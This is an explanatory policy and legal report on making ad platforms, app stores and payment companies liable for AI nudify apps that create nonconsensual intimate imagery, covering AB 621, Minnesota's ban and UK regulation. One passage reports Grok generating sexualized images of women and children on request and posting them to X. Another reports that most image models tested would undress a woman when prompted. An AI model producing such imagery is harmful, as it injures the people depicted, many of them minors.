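# Holding ad networks, app stores and payment processors accountable for harmful AI apps

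## How harmful AI apps are advertised, distributed and paid for

Nudify apps are apps and websites that use AI to turn a photograph of a real, clothed person into a nude or sexual image or video. They produce one kind of nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images, real or synthetic, of a person who did not agree to them. The people pictured are mostly women and girls, and they may never have used or heard of the app.

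The developers are often hard to identify and even harder to sue, so prosecutors, legislators and campaigners have turned to intermediaries. These are companies that advertise the harmful apps, distribute them or handle their payments, but don't build or use them. Ad platforms such as Meta and Google sell and place advertisements, and ad networks do the same across other companies' sites and apps. App stores, chiefly Apple's and Google's, list the apps and bill for them. Banks and card companies process customers' payments on websites. Many of these firms have earned money from nudify apps even though their own rules forbid them. What the firms should owe the people in the pictures is partly a matter of secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. It is also partly a matter of regulation, since a legislature can impose duties that the courts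 have never recognised.

### One app, from model to customer

BAfter was an Android app from a developer in China's Guangxi region. The Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, traced it from advertisement to subscription in an investigation published in July 2026, *Meta's Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*.

Every such app runs on an image model. Early tools such as DeepFaceLab put one person's face on another's body and took skill to run, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of nudification on the forum 4chan. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step, eliminated most of that work, and a developer can now download one. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a public library of AI models. Seven of them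 would undress a woman when given a plain prompt. It is not known which model BAfter ran on, as is normal for these apps. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, note that nudify services advertise their use of generative AI without naming the model, and could find no study that linked the services to the models.

BAfter reached customers through ads on Meta's platforms that showed women in lingerie or nearly naked. The ads ran from a Facebook page named Lynda Jefferson, which had no followers. GatherOne paid for them. It is one of eleven Chinese agencies through which Meta sells nearly all its advertising in China, where the government blocks Facebook and Instagram. GatherOne's role became public only because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose who paid for an ad. Meta bans ads for nudify apps, but it is paid for the ads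 it runs whether or not anyone subscribes. Its revenue from China reached $18.35 billion in 2024, about a tenth of its total. Meta told Bloomberg that it had banned BAfter, and GatherOne told the Tech Transparency Project that it had suspended new account applications for nudify, face-swap and AI girlfriend services.

The ads led to Google Play. Developers submit an app to a store with a description, and the store reviews it against its rules. The Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) explains that age ratings are based on what developers report about their own apps. Google Play listed BAfter as suitable for all ages. When the investigators opened the app, they found a gallery of pornographic face swaps by other users and a tool named "One-Click Undress". In at least six reviews, users complained of sexual images of children. The app had been in the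 store since December 2024 and disappeared in late July 2026.

Nobody has explained how BAfter passed review, but two general difficulties with review are well known. First, developers can deceive reviewers by adding the undressing feature after approval, which Apple calls bait-and-switch, or by cloaking, which means showing reviewers a harmless version of an app or advertisement and customers a different one. Second, many apps are dual-use, meaning they have ordinary lawful uses, such as face swapping, but can also make NCII. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that the operations nudification relies on are each harmless and common in legitimate editing software, so a store cannot simply ban the feature. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swap apps from Apple's and Google's stores and found that 109 could make NCII, according to Indicator's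 *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*.

BAfter's subscriptions ran from €6.99 a week to €169.99 for life. Patane's *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika covering August 2025 to March 2026, describes websites that instead charge in coins, "gems" or "desires" and pay affiliates a share of revenue for each customer they bring in. One site claimed to have generated $2.6 million for its affiliates, which Patane could not verify. These sites don't have to pass an app store's review, but they still need advertising or search traffic, and a way to take payments.

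### Where ten dollars goes

Apple and Google take up to 30% of in-app purchases, though both have charged many smaller developers 15%. At the 30% rate, Google would have earned about €51 from each sale of BAfter's lifetime subscription, ignoring tax.

Intermediaries earn much less from the same sale on a website. An ordinary online merchant in the United States typically pays about 2.9% plus 30 cents, or 59 cents on a $10 sale. Banks class adult sites and similar businesses as high-risk and charge them more. Those rates are mostly private and vary widely, but roughly 5% to 10% is common, or about 50 cents to $1 on a $10 sale before fixed fees. The merchants that banks are least willing to serve get higher quotes. Several firms split the fee, with the largest share usually going to the bank that issued the customer's card and a few cents to the card network.

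Four parties to a card payment matter here. The merchant is the website. A payment processor connects it to the banking system and handles each transaction. The acquirer is the bank that takes card payments for the merchant and is responsible to the card network for the merchant's conduct. The card network, usually Visa or Mastercard, sets the rules for all the banks. One company may act as both processor and acquirer, or sign up thousands of small merchants under its own account.

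A payment company's power over a nudify site depends on its contracts. A processor can close the site's account, and an acquirer can drop the site or the processor that brought it in. The card network has the widest power to cut off the site but earns almost nothing from it. The network ordinarily has no contract with the site, so it has to act through the acquiring bank, which it can fine, press to remove the site and, as a last resort, expel. In an app store, Apple or Google normally bills the customer, so a card network could not single out a nudify app without the store's help, and only the store can easily remove it.

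### Mapping the supporting technologies

Ding and colleagues made what they describe as the first comprehensive map of the technologies behind AI-generated NCII. They drew on more than a hundred sources, including academic studies, journalism, court filings, platform rules and statutes, and included a technology only if several concrete sources documented its involvement. The map sorts the technologies into eleven categories across five roles.

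| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; generative AI models; the apps, sites and chatbots that give users access to them |
| Distribution | Channels where the images circulate, such as social media and dedicated sites |
| Proliferation and discovery | Deepfake creation communities; search engines; ad platforms; app stores |
| Infrastructure | Developer platforms that host models and code; critical services such as cloud hosting, domain names and sign-on |
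| Monetization | Payment processors |

Ad platforms, app stores and payment processors make up three of the eleven, so rules for them may have only a limited effect. The paper's examples also suggest this. Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018, and many members moved to a site named MrDeepFakes. The model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. This movement of sellers and customers to other channels after one is closed is usually called displacement. Yet MrDeepFakes, which had over 650,000 users, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew, which suggests that some suppliers are harder to replace than others.

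The map identifies who plays a part but does not estimate how much abuse would remain if one of them stopped. Ding and colleagues list these ripple effects among the subjects for future research. The map also fits less well when one owner controls the model, app and distribution channel, as with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, Grok began producing thousands of sexualized pictures of women and children at users' request and posting them directly to X, the social network it is built into. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) notes that earlier research had concentrated on dedicated nudify tools and communities, and was less informative about a model inside a public social platform.

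Ding and colleagues also read 63 laws on intimate deepfakes from 44 US states. Only five expressly addressed technology companies. The California and New York laws covered the platforms where the images circulate, while the Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas laws covered the tools used to make them. None of the five specifically addressed ad platforms, app stores or payment processors.

### The size of the trade and its victims

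Revenue estimates range from tens of millions of dollars to billions, mostly because they cover different things. The usual source for websites is *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (July 2025), by Santiago Lakatos and Alexios Mantzarlis for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. They reviewed 85 nudify sites by hand, added data from outside services, and estimated combined revenue at up to $36 million a year. Ding and colleagues cite this as "over" $36 million, although the figure was an upper estimate.

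*Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, published by the Tech Transparency Project in January 2026, tested apps on AI-generated photos of fictional women. The apps that would undress the women had made $117 million over their lifetimes. In October the group repeated the test using the accounts of a fictional 13-year-old boy and broader search terms such as "AI photo editor", and the total was $3.9 billion from 5.5 billion downloads. The figures in both tests come from AppMagic, a firm that tracks app downloads and revenue.

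The second total is the apps' revenue, although *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) gives it as Apple's and Google's own. The stores' share could hardly exceed $1.2 billion. With that many downloads, the total almost certainly includes big general-purpose editors whose customers mostly pay for features other than nudification. By comparison, the ten highest-grossing unsafe face-swap apps still in Apple's store took in a little over $186,000 in a month, according to Indicator's reading of data from another tracking firm, Sensor Tower. Nobody has published a figure for what customers spend on nudification itself inside the stores, and it may be small compared with either total.

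Victims are harder still to count, because many never learn that an image exists. Surveys of young people are the best evidence available. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden cites two in *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). In a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, 15% of public high school students knew of AI-generated NCII depicting someone at their school. Many students can know about the same image, so the 15% is not a victimisation rate. In a 2025 survey by the child-protection group Thorn, 6% of young people said they had been targeted themselves. Lakatos reports a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young respondents said someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were minors. That is more than three times Thorn's figure, though differences in country, age range and wording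 could explain much of the gap.

Counts of images already online give a firmer minimum for public figures. The American Sunlight Project searched eleven deepfake sites in 2024 and found material depicting 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women, or about one in six of the women then serving. *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026) reports that the twelve sites New York prosecutors seized in September 2026 held the likenesses of 1,200 people. None of these numbers can be used to work out how many images an advertisement, a store listing or a card payment made possible, which is what lawmakers targeting intermediaries would most need to know.

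### Other products sold the same way

AI companion apps, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner, reach customers through the same channels. Indicator's *Explicit ads for nudifiers and AI girlfriend apps continue to plague Meta* found more rule-breaking ads for AI girlfriends than for nudifiers. Patane treats the two separately, since a companion need not use a real person's image, though the two can overlap. One app in the GatherOne ads let users build a girlfriend from a photo of anyone. With companion apps, the person at risk is more often the customer, sometimes a minor, which changes who would sue and what a store could have foreseen. The question of accountability also applies to tools for fraud, such as voice cloning for impersonation, but researchers have documented their advertising and billing far less closely.

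### Forms of accountability

The weakest form of accountability is a voluntary rule that a company writes and enforces itself. Google Play forbids "apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing". In October 2026, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate non-consensual intimate imagery, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it for comment. Neither company owes a victim anything merely for failing to enforce its own policy.

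A duty to withdraw after notice begins when somebody reports a problem. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US federal law of 2025, imposes such a duty for images, which platforms must remove within 48 hours of a report. It does not cover the apps that make them. The closest equivalent for apps so far is a cease-and-desist letter. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies such letters about 13 apps in July 2026. A letter like this creates no liability by itself, but it makes it hard for the companies to claim later that they did not know about those apps.

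To hold a company liable for aiding and abetting, a victim would have to prove that it knowingly gave substantial help to someone else who committed a wrong. Inducement is a related claim that covers a company that actively encourages others to commit the wrong.

A duty of care requires companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, whether or not anyone has reported a particular case. Arkansas has something like this for developers. Its attorney general can sue the provider of an image generator that was used for deepfakes and lacked "reasonable safeguards". Strict liability is the most demanding standard, because it makes a company liable for harm however careful it was. Minnesota's 2026 ban comes close to this for the owners of nudify services, because it simply forbids them to let users nudify an image.

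Each step up this scale reduces what a claimant or regulator has to prove about the company's knowledge or conduct. The steps are not ranked by cost to the company, and a single aiding-and-abetting verdict could well exceed a regulator's fine for carelessness. In the United States, a further obstacle is Section 230, the 1996 law that stops courts from treating online services as the publisher or speaker of other people's content. Each step up also gives companies more reason for over-removal, which means removing lawful apps, merchants or speech because keeping them carries legal or reputational risk.

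There are four views on where the law should fall on this scale. Some people would hold a company liable for harm that occurs after it receives specific notice of an app and keeps serving it. Supporters of regulation would place continuing duties on the largest intermediaries and have a public authority enforce them without waiting for a victim to complain. Others would hold an intermediary liable only if it intends or encourages the harm. Supporters of neutrality want app stores and payment systems to serve all lawful businesses alike, and would direct legal action at the people who build and use the apps.

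## The case for liability after warning

With millions of apps on sale, a store can plausibly claim that it did not know what one of them was doing. Supporters of liability after warning argue that once somebody has named the app and shown how it works, a company that keeps serving it does so by choice and should pay for the harm that follows. David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, has pushed this view furthest in practice. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*, he said Apple and Google have a "responsibility to ensure that apps on their platforms do not facilitate sexual abuse".

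UltraViolet Action, a US feminist advocacy group, thinks Apple and Google have had enough warnings. In a May 2026 letter, UltraViolet (2026) and 53 other organisations asked the country's attorneys general to take legal action against both companies. That January, the Tech Transparency Project had identified 47 nudify apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's. Apple then removed 27 and Google removed 31, but Google later reinstated many of them. Neither company explained why it left the others up. When the games company Epic sued Apple over its commission, Apple defended the fee as the price of a safe and reliable store. The signatories also argue in the letter that a company paid for safety should answer for failing to provide it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a Washington research and advocacy group, signed the letter as part of its wider work on platform accountability.

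The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US hotline for reports of child sexual exploitation, would not always require a warning before liability. Its test in *App Store Liability* is whether a store "knows or reasonably should know" that an app breaks the store's own policies by "uniquely enabling" child sexual exploitation through technology. A store could therefore be liable for an app that nobody had reported, if a competent review would have caught it. The standard is otherwise narrow, covering only app stores and only the exploitation of children.

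Survivors consulted by NCMEC compare an app store to a bar that serves someone who is underage or visibly drunk. The comparison works best after a warning, because a bartender can see the customer, while an app reviewer may have seen only the harmless version of an app. If liability is tied to a store's own policies, the store could reduce its exposure by writing weaker ones. Minimum standards for those policies, which the survivors also call for, would partly address this problem.

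### Whether suing developers is enough

The case for pursuing ad networks, app stores and payment processors is stronger if victims and prosecutors cannot stop the developers. A bill analysis prepared for the California Legislature in 2025 described the main perpetrators as "frequently anonymous, overseas, or judgment-proof". Judgment-proof defendants have no assets a court can reach. Campaigners also say the services come back quickly after a closure. San Francisco's lawsuit against nudify websites is a good test of these claims because the city pursued the developers first.

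Chiu sued the operators of 16 of the most-visited sites in August 2024, under state and federal laws on deepfake pornography, intimate images and child pornography, and under California's Unfair Competition Law. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. Several defendants were unnamed, and the city took until March 2025 to file an amended complaint identifying the owners of some of the largest sites. Its investigators identified the owners partly by contacting the companies that provided the sites' search traffic and payments, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*.

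Briver LLC, which the city accused of running two of the sites, was the first to settle. It accepted a permanent injunction against operating any such site and agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). A court approved the settlement on 30 May 2025. The penalty looks small compared with what such sites may earn. Indicator's upper estimate of $36 million a year for 85 sites averages about $420,000 each, and the city had chosen its targets from among the busiest sites.

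By June 2025, ten sites were offline or unreachable from California. Chiu gave an update the following February in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The city had served eight defendants and settled with two of them, Briver and Richard Tang. It expected default judgments against at least three companies and was still trying to serve one more defendant. The number of closed sites had risen to 11.

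The developers were hard but not impossible to identify. The expected defaults fit the claim that they are out of reach, since a judgment against a company that never comes to court is difficult to collect, and two of the three companies have names ending in OÜ, the Estonian equivalent of "Ltd". The lawsuit is weaker evidence on whether developers return after a closure, because the city doesn't count replacement sites, and some of the closed sites may still serve customers outside California. Indicator found its 85 sites operating almost a year after the city sued, so the case had not deterred the whole trade.

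Some domain registrars helped the city take sites down, which supports the argument for involving intermediaries. But those registrars were "willing to cooperate" without anyone suing them, which complicates the argument for liability.

Yvonne Meré, San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024) that the images carry no marks linking them to the site that made them. A victim who doesn't know which app made her picture can't identify the store that sold it or the bank that took the payment. Allowing her to sue intermediaries will not help much unless the person who used the app is caught and identifies it. Public prosecutors need not start from one victim's image, which is a reason to give them a claim of their own.

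### What AB 621 requires

California has gone furthest towards writing liability after warning into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025), signed in October 2025 and in force since January 2026, amended a statute on sexual deepfakes. The statute had covered people who made or published the images, and the bill added anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" them. That wording is broad enough to include app stores, ad platforms and payment companies, although the law does not name them. The bill analysis gave payment processors and "content promoters" as examples.

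Recklessness is a lower standard than knowledge. AB 621 doesn't define it, but in ordinary legal usage it means going ahead despite being aware of a serious risk. A prosecutor could try to prove either state of mind from internal emails, earlier complaints or press reports. That would be slow and uncertain, so the statute lets prosecutors rely on notice instead.

The shortcut applies only to companies whose services keep a "deepfake pornography service" running. That term means a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexually explicit deepfakes. For the shortcut to apply, a person depicted in such material or a public prosecutor must send the company enough evidence to show that it is supporting a service of this kind that breaks the law. The notice must name the deepfake service, describe in general terms what the company provides to it, and give the sender's contact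 details. If the company prominently displays a customer service email address or a reporting process on its website, the sender must use it.

The company then has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop providing its services. A court can extend the period if police need the service to keep running for an investigation. If the company misses the deadline, a court must presume that it knowingly facilitated or recklessly aided the abuse. Presumptions can usually be rebutted, so the company could still bring evidence that it did neither, but pointing out gaps in the other side's proof would no longer be enough.

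Two kinds of claimant can use the law, and they can recover different things.

| | Person depicted | Public prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of harm | Required | Not required |
| Ordinary violation | Actual damages, or $1,500 to $50,000 set by statute | $25,000 per violation |
| Violation with malice | Up to $250,000 set by statute | $50,000 per violation |
| Also available | The defendant's profits, punitive damages, legal fees, an injunction | Legal fees, an injunction |

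AB 621 does not define what counts as one violation. The fines would be trivial for a large company if each app counted once, but could be enormous if each image or sale did. The law exempts internet providers that only carry traffic, and any conduct protected by federal law, including Section 230. A developer's small print forbidding nonconsensual images is not a defence.

### The thirteen apps

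In letters dated 16 July 2026, Chiu named eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's. He accused the companies of knowingly facilitating or recklessly aiding the sale of the images by hosting the apps and handling in-app purchases, according to Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026). The accusation closely follows the wording of AB 621. Malwarebytes reads the emphasis on payments as an attempt to get around Section 230, which courts have often applied to app stores as distributors of other people's software.

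Whether AB 621's presumption could apply depends first on the apps' primary purpose, which is probably the weakest point in the city's case. The apps were marketed as face-swapping tools, and users found the sexual functions after opening them. One app's website, however, offered image styles such as "bikini queen curvy" and "calm busty", and another promised "free and uncensored" videos. But a bikini picture is not nude under the statute, which requires visible genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipple. The city would need to show what customers mainly used each app for, or how its developer designed and sold it.

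If an app failed the primary-purpose test, the city would lose the presumption and also two rules about the app's owner. AB 621 treats the owner of a deepfake pornography service as having created and disclosed the images, and presumes that the owner knew the people in them had not consented. Neither rule applies to a general face-swap app, so the city would have to prove that somebody made and published an explicit image without consent, and that Apple or Google knowingly or recklessly helped. A user who made a picture and kept it private would not have disclosed it, because the statute defines disclosure as making material available to the public.

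The other elements look easier to prove. A store that lists an app, delivers it to phones and bills its customers plainly helps keep it in operation. The statute lists city attorneys as public prosecutors. The letters named the apps and described what the stores did for them, though a company could still argue that the evidence was too weak or came through the wrong channel.

The statutory 30 days would have ended on 15 August. Chiu gave the companies 28 days to explain how they would comply. TechSpot reports that he also demanded recurring reviews to keep replacement apps out, which AB 621 does not require. Under the statute, a new app from a new developer would need a new notice before the presumption could apply, although a long history of notices might help prove recklessness.

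Google said it had removed all five of its apps. Apple removed three of its eight and began closing their developers' accounts. In a statement published by MacRumors' *Apple and Google Hit With Demand to Pull AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026), Apple said it was in contact with the developers of four others, who had to fix violations or risk removal. That leaves one app unaccounted for. Asking for a fix could satisfy the law if the developer removed the undressing feature, because the app would then no longer be a deepfake pornography service. If the feature stayed or came back, Apple would still be supporting the app after notice.

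Chiu's office said it would consider further legal action if the companies did not respond. No suit against either company over the 13 apps had been reported by early December 2026, and on 3 December Sherman, UltraViolet's campaign director, was still urging attorneys general to hold Apple and Google to account. The letters got at least eight apps removed at almost no cost to the city. It is hard to know how much of that was due to AB 621, because both companies had also removed apps that researchers or journalists pointed out, even when they faced no penalty. Without a lawsuit, no judge has had to decide what "primary purpose" means for a face-swap app.

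### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota imposes liability without requiring a prior warning. Its ban, signed on 7 May 2026 and in force since 1 August, applies to anyone who "owns or controls" a website, app or other service that nudifies images. Under the text published by the Minnesota Legislature, "no person may advertise or promote" such a service either. People depicted can sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The maximum civil penalty is $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives.

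It is uncertain how far the law reaches intermediaries. The advertising ban applies to any person, not only developers, so it seems clearly to cover an affiliate who promotes a nudify site for commission. It is less clear whether Meta "advertises" a service when it sells ad space to someone who does. In FOX 9's *Nudification becomes illegal for websites, apps in Minnesota on Aug. 1*, the bill's sponsor, Senator Erin Maye Quade, said that companies making the technology available "in app stores" would no longer be allowed to enable abuse. But customers use the app, not the store, to nudify a picture, so the most natural reading puts the duty on the app's owner. The main prohibition does not obviously apply to a bank or payment processor.

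MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* says Minnesota's law may face free-speech challenges under the First Amendment because it restricts access to software instead of punishing what people do with it. California's AB 621 is less exposed to that objection because it is tied to explicit images of people who did not consent. It is also clearer for intermediaries, since it specifies when their legal position changes and how long they have to act.

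### Warnings that companies ignore

Meta's handling of reported advertisements is better evidence for liability than anything in the record on the 13 apps. In September 2026 Chiu sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter about paid ads on Facebook and Instagram containing apparent child sexual abuse material, some of it made from photographs of real children. The letter, *Advertisements Containing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Chiu, 2026), relies on research by the Tech Transparency Project, much of which his office checked for itself. The group found 332 such ads, 298 of which led to apps that generate images or video. It confirmed that 182 led to apps that can undress people or put them into sex videos.

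The researchers reported 129 of the ads to Meta while they were still running. Meta took at least a week to review the reports, during which some ads gained hundreds more views. It replied that 73 of the 129 ads broke none of its rules. In some cases it removed one ad and cleared an identical one. Meta had earlier told Wired that many of the first ads found predated a new detection system, but hundreds more ran after that statement. A company that reviews a report about a specific ad and leaves the ad up cannot claim that the scale of the problem kept it from noticing.

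Yet those reports could not have triggered AB 621's presumption, because the Tech Transparency Project is neither a person depicted nor a public prosecutor. Watchdogs and journalists find most of these apps and ads, but under the statute their reports count only as ordinary evidence of what a company knew. A prosecutor has to take up the findings and send a notice. In the letter to Meta, Chiu relies on a federal law rather than AB 621. That law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC once they have actual knowledge of it. Chiu suggests that failing to report could also breach California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither theory would directly compensate the children in the pictures. Chiu asked for an answer within 28 days and reserved the right to take legal action.

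The warning sent to payment companies was much less specific. On 22 August 2025, the attorneys general of 44 states and three territories wrote to Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Google and Apple about deepfake NCII. They asked how the companies identified sellers of deepfake tools and content and cut off their payments, and asked them to commit to doing more. They argued that payment companies should refuse such sellers when "on notice" of them, and should also look for them without being prompted (State Attorneys General, 2025). Requiring companies to look for sellers unprompted goes beyond liability after warning and towards a general duty to monitor.

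The letter contained no threats and began by expressing respect for the companies' First Amendment rights. South Carolina's attorney general, Alan Wilson, was blunter. His office's press release, *Attorney General Alan Wilson demands payment platforms stop enabling predators* (2025), put the companies "on notice" that they could face legal consequences. The six states that did not sign the letter were Alabama, Florida, Indiana, Kansas, Montana and Texas. A spokesperson for Florida's attorney general said that "more needs to be done".

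Only Mastercard gave Payments Dive a comment in the days that followed. It said it had "zero tolerance" for unlawful activity and investigated when it saw or learned of "specific instances". None of the six companies appears to have published a formal reply to the attorneys general. Nine months later, UltraViolet complained in a letter that payment companies and search platforms had not heeded the request, though the companies may have acted without saying so publicly.

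Mastercard's answer shows a weakness in the letter as a warning. The letter told the companies that their networks were being used to sell deepfakes but named no merchant for them to cut off. Such a general notice would not meet AB 621's requirement to name the service. A court could base liability on it only by accepting that a payment company can be at fault for continuing to serve a trade it knows about in general terms.

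### Fleites v. MindGeek

A federal court in California came close to accepting this argument in the leading case against a card network. Serena Fleites and 33 other women sued in June 2021. Fleites alleged that a boyfriend had pressured her into making a sexual video when she was 13, that it was posted on Pornhub without her consent, and that copies kept reappearing after she had it removed. The main defendant was Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, now called Aylo. Fleites also sued Visa, claiming it had long known MindGeek was making money from sexual videos of children and kept treating it as a valid merchant.

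Visa replied that it had no direct dealings with MindGeek and did not control what appeared on the sites. It also warned that the theory would make card networks responsible for policing every business that accepts cards. In July 2022 Judge Cormac Carney refused to dismiss the central claim, that Visa had conspired with MindGeek to benefit financially from sex trafficking. He thought a shared purpose could be inferred from Visa's alleged decision to keep serving a merchant it knew was profiting from such material. He was not persuaded that Visa was powerless without a contract, because MindGeek had deleted most of its videos soon after the card networks suspended payments to Pornhub in December 2020.

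The decision shows that a judge can see continued payment service as a form of participation, even when the card network is one step removed from the merchant. At that stage a court assumes the complaint is true and asks whether the law would provide a remedy, so the judge did not find that Visa had done what Fleites alleged. The ruling is more than four years old, and a claim that survives an early motion can be narrowed or thrown out later, so it may not reflect where the case against Visa stands now.

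The reasoning would need adapting to cover nudify apps. Fleites relied on a federal trafficking statute that gives victims a civil claim against those who knowingly benefit from the crime. Making a fake nude from an adult's holiday photograph is a serious wrong, but it does not fit the usual definition of sex trafficking, which involves a commercial sex act. MindGeek was also a single large, famous merchant, whereas a nudify site may be one of thousands of small accounts under another company's name. The card network might never have heard of it, so a specific notice matters more. Those who would require proof of intent, relying on the copyright case *Cox v. Sony*, argue that even a specific notice may not be enough under general legal principles.

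### Notices that are wrong or abusive

Any system that makes companies liable after a complaint gives power to the person who complains. A rival developer could report a legitimate photo editor. Someone could pose as a victim, or a prosecutor could misjudge what an app is for. The company receiving the notice has to decide whether to believe it, and dropping one small customer will often be cheaper than investigating.

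AB 621 deals with some of this by limiting who can send a notice. Complaints from competitors do not start the 30-day period, nor do anonymous ones, because the sender must provide contact details. The company may use those details only to ask for further information, which protects victims who come forward. The sender must also supply evidence that would demonstrate the violation. The primary-purpose test protects general editing software, but it also lets some disguised nudify apps through. Thirty days is long enough to test an app and hear from its developer, as Apple apparently did with four of the apps it was warned about. The TAKE IT DOWN Act allows only 48 hours for images, where the decision is simpler and delay does more damage.

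AB 621 lacks three safeguards that US copyright law has had in its notice system since 1998, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. People who send copyright notices must declare under penalty of perjury that they are entitled to act for the owner. Those who knowingly misrepresent a claim may have to pay for the damage, and users whose material is taken down can send a counter-notice to have it restored. Under AB 621, an app developer whose store listing is removed after a mistaken notice has only whatever appeal the store offers, and a merchant dropped by a bank may have even less recourse.

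These protections could be added without weakening the basic idea. A sworn statement would be a small burden for an honest victim. A right of reply for developers is harder to design, because an anonymous operator abroad could use it to delay action. Copyright's rule that material normally goes back up unless the complainant sues would also greatly benefit the operators of nudify apps. A better version might let the developer respond within the 30 days but leave the decision with the store or bank. That would not protect a developer from a company that prefers to drop anyone who attracts a complaint.

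## The case for duties enforced by regulators

People can only send notices about apps they have found. BAfter was in Google Play for about 19 months before a watchdog exposed it. Supporters of regulation think that stores, ad sellers and payment firms should have to look for such products themselves as a condition of doing business, and that a public authority should check how well they do it. Victims would then no longer have to discover the image, identify the app that made it and find a lawyer before anyone acted.

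Part of the argument is that regulators can act earlier than courts. A court that awards damages two years later cannot recall a picture that a girl's classmates have already copied. A regulator can penalise a store for careless review before any victim comes forward. The American attorneys general moved toward this approach in 2025, when they asked payment companies to look for deepfake sellers on their own initiative.

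Regulation can also be slow. The UK's Online Safety Act became law in 2023. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, the British internet lawyer Smith (2026) writes that three years later, its supporters find enforcement timid and its critics complain that too much content is removed. Smith thinks the scheme was always likely to take years because it made the regulator write and consult on dozens of statutory documents.

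The laws that come closest to what supporters want differ mainly in what sets the duty off.

| Law | Who has the duty | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK disruption orders | Payment, advertising and search firms; app stores as a fallback | A court order about a site in continuing breach | Ofcom, through the courts | Contempt of court |
| UK nudification offence | Makers and suppliers of the tools | Supplying a tool; for hosts, knowing about it | Police and prosecutors | Three years in prison |
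| EU Digital Services Act | The largest app stores and ad platforms | Having 45 million monthly users in the EU | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act ban | Providers and users of AI systems | Marketing or using a prohibited system | Mainly national authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Australian codes and standards | App stores, AI services, model libraries | Offering the service in Australia | eSafety | A$49.5 million |
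| US gambling payments act | Card, bank transfer and similar payment systems | Taking part in a covered system | Financial regulators and the Federal Trade Commission | The regulators' ordinary sanctions |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms that host users' content | A valid report of an image | Federal Trade Commission | About $53,000 per violation |
| US state age-check laws | App stores and developers | A new account or a child's download | Mostly state attorneys general | Varies by state |

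### Cutting off a site in the United Kingdom

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces safety duties on social networks, search engines, pornography sites and many other online services. It can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Banks and ad networks have no such standing duty, but under section 144 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can ask a court to order them to stop serving a site that breaks the rules, which Ofcom calls a business disruption measure.

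The first type, a service restriction order, can bind anyone who provides an "ancillary service". The Act defines this as a service that helps to provide the site, directly or indirectly, or that displays or promotes its content. Its examples include payment services, search engines, and ad networks that provide the offending site with income by placing ads on it. An ad on Facebook for a nudify site would fall more naturally under the part of the definition about promotion.

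To get a court order against an intermediary such as a payment company, Ofcom must show that a site's provider has failed to meet a legal requirement and that the failure continues. Usually the provider must also have ignored a formal decision, although Ofcom can go to court earlier if the risk is serious enough. The judge must find the order appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK and proportionate to the risk, after considering the rights of the site, the intermediary and the site's British users. An order can force a payment company to end its contract with the site. It must have an end date or a fixed period, and as far as possible it must affect only the site's UK operation.

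Under section 146 of the Online Safety Act, a court can order an app store or internet provider to impede access to a service only if a service restriction order has failed to prevent significant harm or probably would fail. Even then, removing an app from a store may not disable copies already on people's phones. The Tech Transparency Project found in October 2026 that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their stores.

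Ofcom does not appear to have obtained either type of order by early December 2026. In May 2026 it fined the provider of a suicide forum £950,000 for breaching its duties and began preparing a court application for one. Campaigners link the forum to more than 130 deaths in the UK. The forum then closed a gap in its geoblock, which blocks visitors with British internet addresses. Ofcom (2026) announced in July that it had no legal route left. Most people in the UK could no longer open the forum, so there was no continuing breach to put before a judge. Ofcom had considered asking for a conditional order that would take effect if the forum lifted the block, but the Act does not provide for one.

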